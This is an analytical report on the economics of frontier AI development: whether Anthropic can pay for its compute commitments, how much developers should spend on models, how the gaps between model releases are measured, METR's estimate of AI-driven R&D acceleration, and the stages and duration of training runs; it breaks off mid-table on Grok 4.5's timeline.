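If the cloud companies kept spending $700 billion a year, the annual cost would reach about $780 billion by the fifth year. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue would have to grow by about 50% a year to match that cost. This calculation probably overstates the problem, because some of the construction serves ordinary cloud customers, advertising and search, and other companies sell AI too. But it leaves out any return for investors. The industry as a whole, like Anthropic, needs several more years of very fast growth.

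### Why the money may not come back

Anthropic's costs are much firmer than its revenue. About 80% of its first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by usage, and Kahn notes that many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue that it had not yet earned, which would cover only 15% of the compute payments due in the 12 months after September. Multi-year contracts with fixed minimums would reduce this mismatch, and Anthropic has been offering discounts to customers who sign them.

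Short model lives make the mismatch worse. Among app developers who switch freely, a typical frontier model version loses half its market share in 12 weeks, while Anthropic's computing contracts run for years. Anthropic has to keep producing models good enough to keep the same data centres in use, and one weak generation could leave it paying for capacity that customers don't want.

Price competition could also quickly reduce profits. In the second quarter, an 8.4% price cut with no change in sales volume would have eliminated Anthropic's operating profit. Lower prices would attract more use, but serving it would take more compute. Anthropic warns in its filing that it may have to cut prices, and Parekh expects OpenAI to use Anthropic's published margins to decide how far to undercut it.

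Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth has already slowed, from 144% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47% in the third. In *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, Williams (2026) writes that demand for Anthropic's products, including its programming tool Claude Code, may be close to saturation, in which case the company could struggle to pay its bills. Anthropic expects its growth to decline.

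A sudden slowdown would be especially costly because Anthropic typically has to order compute 12 to 18 months ahead. If revenue kept growing 47% a quarter, it would be nearly seven times as high after 15 months. If growth fell at once to 12% a quarter, revenue would be 1.8 times as high. A company that ordered capacity for 47% growth and got 12% would have almost four times as much as it needed.

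### Why Anthropic can probably pay

That second path is still enough for the commitments Anthropic has signed. Revenue growth of 12% a quarter is about 59% a year, and at that rate the commitments would take half of revenue through 2030. Even after the slowdown that worried investors in the third quarter, revenue was growing almost four times as fast.

Existing customers account for much of that growth. Rijo reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means customers from a year earlier were together spending about nine times as much, even after accounting for those who left. The number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from 950 to more than 11,900 in the year to September. These figures are better evidence of current demand than of future demand, because usage-based spending can fall as fast as it rises, but they do make saturation by September look unlikely.

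Mowshowitz blames Anthropic's third-quarter slowdown on disappointing models, strong competition from OpenAI, data retention rules that put off some customers, and possibly the season. He expects growth to recover in the fourth quarter. If he is right, demand for AI is not running out, but Anthropic's revenue depends heavily on how its latest model compares with its rivals'.

Signing fewer long contracts would also have been expensive. Anthropic needed costly short-term compute in the third quarter because it had not secured enough capacity in advance. The average price it pays for compute should fall as more of its ordered capacity arrives.

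EconoTimes reports that in December 2025 Amodei described planning around a scenario near the 10th percentile, where revenue is lower than in about nine out of ten outcomes the company considers likely. If Anthropic still follows that rule, it has roughly a 90% chance, by its own forecasts, of earning enough to meet its commitments. The rule depends on the accuracy of those forecasts, but it is more cautious than the size of the contracts suggests.

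Investors and lenders are still willing to pay for the expansion. Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) reports a price above the expected range and a valuation of $1.5 trillion, about 22 times Anthropic's annualized revenue. A high share price makes Anthropic less likely to run out of money during a few bad quarters, but it doesn't show that the spending will pay off, since investors have overvalued new technologies before.

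Anthropic can probably pay for the compute it has ordered through 2030, because the growth it needs is much slower than its growth so far. OpenAI's position looks considerably weaker, although outsiders know much less about it. The cloud companies depend on both, but they have other customers and could rent out unused capacity, probably at a lower price. The main danger for Anthropic is that it will keep signing larger contracts as long as growth continues, and would then owe far more than it does now if growth slowed in 2028.

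### How much to spend on the next model

A developer can recover all its spending and still have spent too much. The average return on a model is its lifetime gross profit divided by its development cost. The marginal return, which is the extra gross profit from the last dollar spent, determines whether a bigger budget is worthwhile.

Suppose a model's lifetime gross profit, in billions of dollars, is 6 times the square root of its development cost C. Doubling the cost then raises gross profit by about 41%.

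| Development cost | Lifetime gross profit | Average return per dollar | Return on each dollar added since the row above | Profit after development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $8.5 billion | 4.2 | – | $6.5 billion |
| $4 billion | $12.0 billion | 3.0 | 1.8 | $8.0 billion |
| $8 billion | $17.0 billion | 2.1 | 1.2 | $9.0 billion |
| $16 billion | $24.0 billion | 1.5 | 0.9 | $8.0 billion |
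| $32 billion | $33.9 billion | 1.1 | 0.6 | $1.9 billion |

The developer's profit is highest when it spends $9 billion. At $16 billion, the model still earns back one and a half times its cost and looks like a success in the accounts, but the last $8 billion of spending brought in only $7 billion. At $32 billion, the developer still makes a profit, but less than half of what it would have made by spending $9 billion.

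More generally, if gross profit is K·C^β, with K constant and β between 0 and 1, gross profit minus C is highest when βK·C^(β−1) = 1. The best budget is therefore a fraction β of the gross profit it produces, and the average return at that budget is 1/β. With β at 0.5, as in the table, a developer should stop increasing its budget when it expects the model to return twice its cost. The ratio of two in Amodei's first example of a profitable model would be ideal for such a developer, and a lower ratio would suggest overspending.

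GPT-5's gross profit was about 0.4 times its R&D charge, which was too low for any β below 1 unless much of the research also served later models. Anthropic's comparable ratio for 2026 was between 2 and 3.5, depending on how much its research staff and data cost. If β is 0.5, that range would mean Anthropic spent about the right amount on research in 2025, or too little.

Nobody has a reliable estimate of β, but Zhang and colleagues' study of OpenRouter allows a rough one. At a fixed price, a 2.7-fold increase in sales requires a capability gain of about 0.36 standard deviations. Frontier capability rises by 1.03 standard deviations a year, while the cost of training runs rises 3.5-fold a year. If spending caused all of that improvement, β would be about 2.2 for a company with a small market share. Doubling its budget would then more than quadruple its sales, and it should keep increasing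 its spending until it dominated the market or ran out of money.

The true figure is surely lower, because much of the improvement comes from better methods, some of which rivals share, and because OpenRouter's customers are unusually quick to switch. β would be about 0.56 if spending caused a quarter of the improvement, and 1.1 if it caused half, in which case there would again be a case for spending without limit. A developer therefore can't tell from this evidence whether its next model should cost half of what it expects to earn or as much as it can raise.

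The formula also assumes that rivals don't respond, that the developer knows in advance how capable the model will be, and that a larger budget doesn't delay the release. A longer training run gives competitors more time to take customers from the current model, so the last assumption makes large runs look better than they are.

### Too much for the companies, too little for society

When rivals do respond, each company's best choice can leave all of them worse off. Suppose four equal developers compete for $40 billion of lifetime gross profit, and each one's share depends on its spending raised to the power β, relative to everyone else's. Economists call this a contest. With N equal developers competing for a total of V, each spends until its marginal return is 1, which gives

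total spending = β(1 − 1/N)V

With β at 0.5, the four developers spend $3.75 billion each, or $15 billion in total. If they all halved their budgets, each would keep its quarter of the market and save almost $1.9 billion. But any one of them could then return to $3.75 billion, raise its share from 25% to 32%, and gain $2.8 billion of gross profit for an extra $1.9 billion. The lower budgets would therefore not last without an enforceable agreement.

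As β rises, the four developers would spend a larger share of the gross profit they compete for. With β at 1, they would spend three quarters of it. Above 1.33, the formula gives total spending greater than that profit, so at least one developer would have to spend less or leave the market.

Similar pressure affects orders for data centres. Amodei reserved so much capacity in advance because he thought a shortage could send customers to competitors. Mowshowitz finds the same concern in Anthropic's research plans. The company describes using AI to build better AI as essential to its business and says it will lose to its rivals otherwise.

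The contest makes spending look more wasteful than it is because it holds the size of the market fixed. Better models also attract new customers and let existing customers do more, so some of the extra gross profit comes from outside the industry rather than from a rival.

Zhang and colleagues measured how fast rivals take each other's sales, but they conclude that developers may still be investing less than would be best for society. This is possible because developers collect only part of the value they create. If a company would pay $100 for a job that an AI model does for $20, the developer doesn't receive the other $80. Because the price of a given level of capability falls so fast, much of the benefit of each model soon passes to customers. Rivals also learn from one another's methods without paying for them.

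Which effect is larger depends mainly on how much customers gain beyond what they pay, and company accounts contain almost no information about that. The accounts also leave out harm to other people, such as from accidents or misuse, and this harm would reduce how much society should want developers to spend. Even if total spending is too low, companies could be wasting money on overlapping experiments, in which case sharing more research would help more than larger budgets.

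## Measuring the gaps between successive models

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. That was 392 days after GPT-5, 133 days after the last model that OpenAI had described as a new base, and 56 days after its previous release, GPT-5.6 Sol. Analysts could reasonably use any of these gaps to estimate how long a model can earn revenue before its successor arrives, but the longest is seven times the shortest.

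### Four tests of a new generation

A new generation can mean a new whole number in the name, a new base model, a hundredfold rise in training compute, or a fixed rise in capability. The table applies all four definitions to the GPT series. The dates come from Thompson's timeline in *GPT 6* (2026), and the time horizons come from Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*. A model's time horizon, as METR measures it, is how long humans take to do programming tasks that the model completes 50% of the time.

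| Model | Release date | Days since last whole number | Days since last major base model | Hundredfold compute? | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | June 11, 2018 | – | – | – | – |
| GPT-2 | February 14, 2019 | 248 | 248 | yes | – |
| GPT-3 | May 28, 2020 | 469 | 469 | yes | 9 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 14, 2023 | 1,020 | 1,020 | yes | 5 minutes |
| GPT-4.5 | February 27, 2025 | – | 716 | no | – |
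| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | 877 | – | no | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| GPT-5.5 | April 23, 2026 | – | 420 | not known | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3, 2026 | 392 | 133 | not known | – |

A new whole version number is the easiest sign of a new generation to spot, but the company chooses when to use one. According to a news report that Thompson quotes, OpenAI hadn't decided a month before launch whether to call Astra GPT-6 or something like GPT-5.7. If it had used the second name, the measured gap between GPT-5 and the next generation would have been longer, even though the models were the same.

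The base-model column counts only the major steps. Greg Brockman called GPT-5.5, code-named Spud, "a new pre-train", and GPT-6 came from OpenAI's largest training run so far. Counting every new base model would give much shorter gaps. The 13 base models whose losses OpenAI published average about one every four months since ChatGPT's release, but they include cheaper designs such as GPT-4o's and at least one model that OpenAI hasn't released. Outsiders also often can't tell whether a version has a new base, as with GPT-5.2.

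The compute test worked well up to GPT-4 and then failed, since GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5. Frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, so a hundredfold rise takes about 2.9 years (ln 100 / ln 5), and a model with a hundred times GPT-4's compute was due around January 2026. GPT-6 is the first OpenAI model with a real chance of reaching that level. If GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's compute, as the old pattern would imply for half a version number, GPT-6 needed ten times GPT-4.5's compute. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the training run used more than 100,000 chips. That is at least 1.7 times the mid-range estimate for GPT-4.5, so faster chips and a longer run would have to supply most of the remaining factor of six. If GPT-6 did pass the test, this generation took 1,269 days, the longest in the series.

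The gains between earlier generations suggest a threshold for the capability test. Epoch AI calculates that the time horizon rose 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Obsolete interprets the smaller second rise as a relative slowdown, but notes that it took five months less. A 36-fold rise is 5.2 doublings and a 25-fold rise is 4.6, so after adjusting for time there is no slowdown, with the time horizon doubling every 197 days from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and every 189 days from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

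A 30-fold rise, between the two, takes 4.9 doublings. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts the doubling time for newer models at about 3.5 months. At that rate, the generation after GPT-5 would be due around January 2027. On the ECI, GPT-5 scored 24 points more than GPT-4, and at 14 points a year another 24 points would take until about April 2027. On either trend, GPT-6 arrived before a full generation of progress had built up.

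These dates are uncertain because the measurements behind them are uncertain. The newsletter Understanding AI gives time horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5, a 45-fold rise. The choice of test matters even more for GPT-6. In the results OpenAI published in *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scores 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 60.9. On Terminal-Bench Science, a set of scientific computing tasks, GPT-6 scores 64.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol 22.4%, a gap large enough to mark a new generation.

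### How doubling put GPT-5 in 2028

The first three gaps between whole-numbered GPT models, 248, 469 and 1,020 days, roughly double each time. In early 2025, a commenter on a web forum used this pattern to calculate a release date of September 20, 2028, for GPT-5. The commenter didn't believe the date, because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had just promised GPT-5 within months. Doubling 1,020 days exactly gives October 13, 2028, more than three years after GPT-5 was released.

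Three gaps give only two ratios, far too few to establish a trend. The apparent doubling also depends on dating GPT-3 from its research paper. OpenAI gave selected developers access two weeks after the paper, and opened the model to everyone only on November 18, 2021. If GPT-3 is dated from that general release, the gap before it was 1,008 days and the gap after it was 481, so the gaps did not double and were already getting shorter before GPT-4.

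People now misread the shrinking gaps between models. Segreto (2026), in *The Release Clock*, counted 67 flagship releases from seven developers and found that the average gap between releases across the industry fell from 38 days in 2023 to 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in 2026 up to mid-July. Extending the curve gives a new frontier model every day by about 2029. Segreto offers that date partly as a warning, since the curve mixes two different things.

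### One company's gap and the industry's

If companies release models at intervals of g₁, g₂ and so on, the industry's gap G follows from

1/G = 1/g₁ + 1/g₂ + …

If eight companies each release a model every 60 days, the industry releases one every 7.5 days on average. If eight more companies join at the same pace, that average gap halves, even though each company still takes 60 days to release a successor to its own model.

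The table shows average gaps in days. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) gives yearly release rates for five developers, which convert directly into gaps. The OpenAI row marked "rebuilt" is based on the main GPT and reasoning models in Thompson's timeline, with each gap counted in the year it ended.

| Developer | Segreto, 2024 | Segreto, 2025 | Segreto, 2026 to July | SwiftAlerts, year to June 2026 |
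|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 116 | 55 | 29 | 61 |
| OpenAI | 103 | 52 | 35 | 73 |
| OpenAI, rebuilt | – | 76 | 53 | – |
| Google | – | – | – | 91 |
| DeepSeek | – | – | – | 183 |
| All developers counted | 29 | 14 | 8 | 21 |

The rebuilt gaps for OpenAI are about 50% longer than Segreto's, but both fell by around 30% between 2025 and 2026. The 2026 average stays at 53 days when GPT-6's September release is included. The downward trend is therefore more reliable than the length of the gaps. Anthropic's gap could be 29 or 61 days, depending on which releases count as major.

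Segreto attributes the shrinking gap between the industry's releases largely to the number of companies. The number of companies explains why the industry's gap is much shorter than any one company's, but it explains less of the change since 2024. Based on the listed gaps, OpenAI and Anthropic made about 7 of the 12 releases in 2024 and about 12 of the 23 in 2026. Their share changed little, so the two leaders sped up about as much as the whole industry.

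SwiftAlerts found that Anthropic and OpenAI were accelerating and that Google, Meta and DeepSeek were not. Its counting rule excludes point releases, yet five of the six main GPT models that OpenAI released in the year to June 2026 were point releases, so its rate of five a year for OpenAI must include several of them. It also describes DeepSeek's pace as quarterly while giving a rate of two a year. Both counts show no frontier release from Meta after Llama 4 in April 2025, but neither is reliable for Meta, since by early September 2026 Axios was listing it among the companies announcing updates to their leading models.

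A broader count makes the pace look even faster. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026), which a machine compiled from public web pages, lists 223 releases from ten developers. The average gap between releases fell from 17.4 days in 2023 to 4.3 in 2025. The report also separately tracks models that took first place on one benchmark index. The average of the last five gaps between these models fell from 147 days at the end of 2024 to 16 a year later, then rose to 28 by July 2026. So releases kept coming faster in 2026 while new leaders came more slowly, though the data are weak and a different index might show a different trend.

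Google's autumn releases show how quickly these comparisons go out of date. Google announced Gemini 4 Neon on November 18 (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*). It was the company's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). That is about one every twelve days, compared with one about every 91 days in the year to June.

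Those four models share the number 4, so they were not four generations. AiSeek's *Google introduces Gemini 4 Neon, ranked #3 overall at its xhigh level* (2026) places Neon between a faster model called Hydrogen and a more powerful one called Carbon. Neon scored one point more than Carbon on the Artificial Analysis index, at about 17% lower cost per task. Even a small step can displace the default model. Constantin's *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* (2026) reports that Neon replaced Gemini 4 Argon in the Gemini app. Argon therefore had at most seven weeks there as a Gemini 4 flagship.

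### What release dates leave out

OpenAI released six numbered versions between GPT-5 and GPT-6. The gaps between successive releases ranged from 28 to 97 days and averaged 56. These short gaps often matter more for estimating a model's revenue than the 392 days between GPT-5 and GPT-6, because customers move to point releases too. The gaps between base models are more useful for estimating when a company will next pay for a major pretraining run.

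Announcements and limited releases can shift a model's date by months. OpenAI announced o3 on December 20, 2024, and released it 117 days later. GPT-6 went first to a limited set of organisations, with wider access promised over the following days, so its 392-day gap slightly understates the wait for most customers. An analyst can use either first outside access or general availability, but has to use the same event for every model. Mixing them can create a false trend, as the two possible dates for GPT-3 show.

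Models that a company hasn't released are harder to allow for. If a company finishes two models at times F₁ and F₂ and holds them back for H₁ and H₂ before release, then

release gap = (F₂ − F₁) + (H₂ − H₁)

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it about seven months later. It finished training GPT-5.5 in March 2026 and released it about one month later. The gap between the two releases was therefore about six months shorter than the gap between their training completion dates. Obsolete notes that after GPT-4, developers began releasing models almost as soon as they had trained them. This shortened the gaps between releases, but only once, because the delay before release can't fall below zero.

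The last difficulty is how to count a gap that hasn't ended. On December 5, 2026, 93 days had passed since GPT-6 with no GPT-7. Treating those 93 days as a complete gap would make OpenAI's releases look far too frequent. Leaving them out also biases the average, because the gaps still open on any given day tend to be the long ones. If releases came at a constant average rate, the right estimate of the average gap would be the total time observed, including the open gap, divided by the number of completed gaps. For whole-numbered models since GPT-4, that is (877 + 392 + 93) / 2, or 681 days, compared with 635 if the open gap is left out. The rate hasn't been constant, so neither average is a good forecast of when GPT-7 will be released.

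### Whether AI is shortening the gaps

In June 2026, Ethan Mollick, an academic who writes about AI, argued that if AI can improve itself even slightly, the companies where this happens should release products and models faster. He saw this speedup only at Anthropic and OpenAI. SwiftAlerts' chart seemed to support this until Google released four models in seven weeks. Google may have gained the same advantage by the autumn, but it is more likely that release counts are a poor test of self-improvement, because a company can always release more often by improving each model less.

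METR had much better evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous 18 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9.

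METR's rough guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and it thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. Working on their own, the models still couldn't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

Outsiders can't check the central judgement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The public evidence is weaker. Adding models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no change in pace before or after, but he thinks the scores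 of unreleased models rule that out.

METR measured the speed of improvement, which is related to the release gap by

release gap = improvement per release ÷ speed of improvement

By Segreto's count, Anthropic's gap between models fell from 116 days in 2024 to 55 in 2025. By METR's baseline, its models were still mostly improving at the old speed then, so the gap must have shrunk mainly because each model was a smaller improvement on the last. From 2025 to 2026 the gap fell from 55 days to 29, a factor of 1.9, which is what METR's estimate would produce if the improvements stayed the same size. Both numbers are too imprecise to expect so close a match. With METR's lower estimate of 1.4, the gap would have fallen only to 39 days, and smaller improvements would have to explain the rest.

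Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes how much of the speed-up AI deserves credit for. Progress in methods needs both researchers and compute for their experiments, and in the model Tadepalli uses it is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

If AI makes researchers four times as productive, progress becomes 2.1 times as fast. But the company then has a strong reason to buy more compute for experiments. If it also quadruples that compute, progress becomes four times as fast, and labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying METR's 80% by this 55% gives AI a 44% share, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that its share is below half.

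The two estimates of AI's contribution differ by about nine days per release. If AI caused 80% of a 1.9-fold speed-up, Anthropic's 2026 gap would have been about 47 days without it, instead of 29. If AI caused half, the gap would have been 38 days. The two accounts are fairly similar, since in Tadepalli's the company buys the extra compute because AI has made its researchers more productive. But they differ on cost, because if much of the speed-up depends on R&D compute, a developer has to keep paying for shorter gaps, and one that runs short of money will slow down even if it has equally good AI researchers.

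Reports from Anthropic's staff broadly support METR's estimate. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that doubling the overall pace of progress requires discovering better methods two to three times as fast. That requires researchers to work four to nine times as fast, because their experiments still need compute. In a March 2026 poll described in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the median estimate among 130 research staff was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much. On Cotra's assumptions, that gives an overall speed-up of roughly 1.5 to 1.7, a little below METR's central estimate. This is only mild support, because people often misjudge their own productivity.

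These findings may not apply to other companies. The gaps between OpenAI's models shortened in 2024 and 2025 with little help from AI. More post-training on similar base models is a better explanation, since OpenAI's pretraining loss was mostly flat in those years. Competition also pushes companies to release whatever they have. Axios reports that Anthropic, Google and Meta all announced updates to their leading models in the week OpenAI released GPT-6, and it is unlikely that all four companies made research breakthroughs within the same few days.

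The easier ways to shorten a gap are running out. Segreto calls the move from occasional flagships to frequent small releases a one-time change, and releasing models as soon as they are trained is largely one too. Google may still be moving to frequent small releases. At Anthropic, further large reductions would have to come mostly from faster research, and METR found no obvious bottleneck to more acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, so outside readers can't tell how close they are.

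## Estimating development time stage by stage

A company that releases a model every two months may have worked on each one for a year or more, so the time between releases is a poor guide to development time. An analyst can estimate development time by listing the stages, finding out how long each takes, and working out which have to wait for others.

| Stage | What has to finish first | What can run at the same time |
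|---|---|---|
| Power, buildings and chips | financing and permits | almost everything else, on older chips |
| Experiments and data | very little | construction, and work on earlier models |
| Pretraining | enough chips, the main design choices, most of the data | preparing tasks for reinforcement learning |
| Post-training | the base model | several specialist versions, early testing |
| Final testing | a nearly finished model | preparing to serve customers |
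| Staged release | most of the final testing | further post-training |

Development time is the length of the longest chain of stages that have to wait for one another, which project planners call the critical path. If a new cluster takes eight months to arrive and the data take five months to prepare in the meantime, preparing the data in four months won't bring the release forward.

### Power, buildings and chips

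The time a developer needs to get more compute depends on how much more it wants. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates these lead times.

| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data centre | about $3 billion | 1–2 years |
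| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Pay for a new chip factory | about $300 billion | 4–5 years |

On these figures, each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year, although Epoch AI thinks the true effect could be as small as four months.

Construction times for the sites that Epoch AI tracks range from just over a year to about 3.6 years, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). Of the five gigawatt-scale projects due in 2026, xAI's Colossus 2 had the shortest projected construction time, at 12 months (Quartz, 2026). The first Colossus, with over 100,000 H100 chips, took only 122 days, but it needed less than a third of the power, so it is a poor basis for a forecast.

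Large sites also open in phases. Epoch AI's article on lead times projected that Meta's Hyperion site would open in late 2029 or 2030, while Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projects that its first phase will open in January 2028. Both could be right, and a developer could start training in the first buildings about two years before the last ones open.

Construction delays a model only if the model needs more compute than the developer already has. A company can often avoid waiting by giving the next run a larger share of its existing chips. Epoch AI thought this could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for one or two years after growth in the total supply of chips slowed.

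### Experiments and data

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a paper on a reasoning model Microsoft released in June 2026, describes this stage in unusual detail. Researchers tested each design change on a "ladder" of models of increasing size, because many changes that help a small model help a large one less. Changes that passed became part of the standard design, which was the starting point for the next round of tests.

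A single test is quick. The final model uses about 35 billion of its parameters for each token, and Microsoft trained it on 33.55 trillion tokens. At six FLOP per parameter per token, that took about 7×10^24 FLOP. A test model that uses 6.1 billion parameters per token, and trains on 150 tokens for each of those parameters, takes about 0.5% of that compute. But the rounds have to run one after another, so extra chips can shorten each round but can't reduce the number of rounds.

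The tests can also reveal scheduling problems. Microsoft compared its design with one that used a different layout of specialised sub-networks. To match the results of Microsoft's design, the alternative needed only about 6% more computation but 37% more time. A developer that compared designs only by FLOP could easily choose one that delays its release.

Data preparation can run alongside these tests. Microsoft processed all its web pages, code, books and papers itself and tried to remove text written by AI.

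There is little good evidence on how long this stage lasts. GPT-5.5 came out of two years of research, but much of that research also serves later models. Since researchers can always do another round of research, this stage usually ends when the company decides to start the large training run, often when the chips become available.

### The length of a pretraining run

Pretraining is the easiest stage to calculate:

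run length = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into useful calculation. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second, so 100,000 of them at 30% utilisation deliver 3×10^19 FLOP per second. At that rate, a run of 5×10^26 FLOP takes 1.67×10^7 seconds, or 193 days.

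| Change to the example | Run length |
|---|---|
| None | 193 days |
| Utilisation of 20% instead of 30% | 289 days |
| 100,000 newer chips, each 2.5 times as fast | 77 days |
| Newer chips, but only 20% utilisation | 116 days |
| Original chips, with a fresh start after 60 days | 253 days |
| Original chips, going back to a copy saved 14 days earlier | 207 days |

The factor of 2.5 is roughly the ratio of peak speed between Nvidia's GB200 and its H100. Newer chips help a great deal, but part of the gain is lost if engineers can't keep them as busy. The 193-day estimate is uncertain because outsiders rarely know either the total FLOP or the utilisation to within 30%.

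Microsoft trained its model on about 8,000 GB200 chips. The run would have taken about two weeks at 30% utilisation, or about four at 15%. Pretraining is probably a small part of development time for a model of that size, though frontier runs last much longer.

Adding chips shortens a training run only up to a point. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* explains that more chips on one run have to exchange more data every second, and eventually the added chips spend most of their time waiting for data.

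### Breakdowns during a run

In most large runs the chips work in step, so one failed part can stop all of them. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) summarises the best-known record of these failures, from Meta's 2024 paper on Llama 3. During 54 days of pretraining on 16,384 H100s, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours. Hardware caused 78% of them. Automatic recovery still kept the run training more than 90% of the time.

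*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) has a newer and larger record, from a pretraining run on about 32,000 chips that had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers and spent 95–97% of its time training. In *From Detection to Recovery*, Erben and colleagues (2026) monitored a much smaller cluster of 504 newer B200 chips for 55 days and recorded 17 failures. The table puts the three records on one scale, assuming eight chips per server.

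| Cluster | Interruptions per 1,000 servers a day | Time between interruptions at 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 16,384 chips | 3.8 | 30 minutes |
| Newer run, about 32,000 chips | 2.3 | 50 minutes |
| B200 cluster, 504 chips | 4.9 | 23 minutes |

Seventeen failures are too few to show that newer chips break down more often, but there is no sign that the problem has gone away. *MCCL* (2026) reaches a similar figure for a hypothetical cluster of 100,000 chips. Even if each network link failed only once in five years on average, the cluster would have its first failure within half an hour.

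If interruptions leave a cluster training 95–97% of the time, they add only 6 to 10 days to a 193-day run. On 100,000 chips, interruptions would come about three times as often as on 32,000, and if each caused the same delay, they would add 20 to 36 days. Restarting a larger cluster may also take longer, so an analyst should allow at least a month for interruptions.

Hidden errors are harder to plan for. A faulty chip sometimes produces wrong numbers without stopping, which engineers call silent data corruption. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), it caused six of the Llama 3 interruptions, and Google estimated that it happened every week or two while training Gemini. In the 32,000-chip run, engineers traced 37 interruptions from numerical problems to seven servers, and finding the cause took several hours to several days. The worst case is an error that nobody notices for weeks, because the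 developer may have to go back to a copy of the model saved before the error.

### Why developers don't train for two years

Epoch AI studied 38 language models, each among the five largest when it appeared, and found that training time had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It estimates that training runs longer than about nine months are wasteful, and that frontier models would reach this limit around May 2027 (90% interval: August 2025 to September 2029).

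Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, explain why such a limit exists. A run mostly keeps the chips and methods it started with, while a competitor that starts later can use better ones. Suppose chips and methods together improve at a rate g, and a run has to end at time T. If it starts at time S, the effective compute it gets is proportional to

(T − S) × e^(gS)

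Starting earlier increases the first factor and reduces the second. Their product is highest when T − S = 1/g, so the best run length is 1/g.

Epoch AI currently estimates that better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year, and that the amount of calculation chips provide per dollar grows by a factor of 1.35 each year. So g is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or 1.40, and the best length for a training run is 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. A developer that trained for a full year would get about 6% less effective compute than one that started 3.4 months later and finished on the same day, even though its chips ran for 40% longer.

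The limit depends heavily on the rate of improvement. In 2022, *The longest training run* estimated it at 3.55 years if only hardware improved and 1.22 years if methods improved too. Including budget growth as well cut the estimate to 2.52 months, but Epoch AI now gives budget growth less weight because developers can add new chips during a run. If AI assistance made methods improve ninefold a year instead of threefold, the limit would fall to 4.8 months and the 193-day run would be too long.

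Developers probably don't choose run lengths this way. *Empirical Evidence Against The Longest Training Run* argues that they mostly weigh what the model would gain from more training against the disadvantages of releasing it late. That seems more realistic, and it still implies a rough ceiling of about a year. Llama 3's largest model took about two months to train and GPT-4.5 probably took three to five and a half, so an estimate of two to six months covers most frontier runs.

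### From base model to release

Post-training can't properly start until there is a base model. Reinforcement learning is then hard to speed up because the model has to generate answers, receive scores and update its weights before the next step can begin. Microsoft's model went through thousands of these steps. Microsoft saved time by training three specialist versions (one for science and mathematics, one for programming, and one for helpfulness and safety) and then combining them. If the three training runs happen in parallel, this stage takes as long as the slowest run plus the time to combine the versions.

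Testing overlaps with this work. Microsoft's testers attacked the model throughout development so engineers could fix weaknesses before release. Some checks still have to wait for the final version because later training can undo earlier fixes.

The base model of Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), has 1.5 trillion parameters, three times as many as the model it was meant to replace. SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.5 on tens of thousands of Nvidia GB300 chips, according to TMTPost's *SpaceXAI联手Cursor发布Grok 4.5，面向编程与智能体任务*.

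| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May or June 5 | Musk announced that the base model had finished training |
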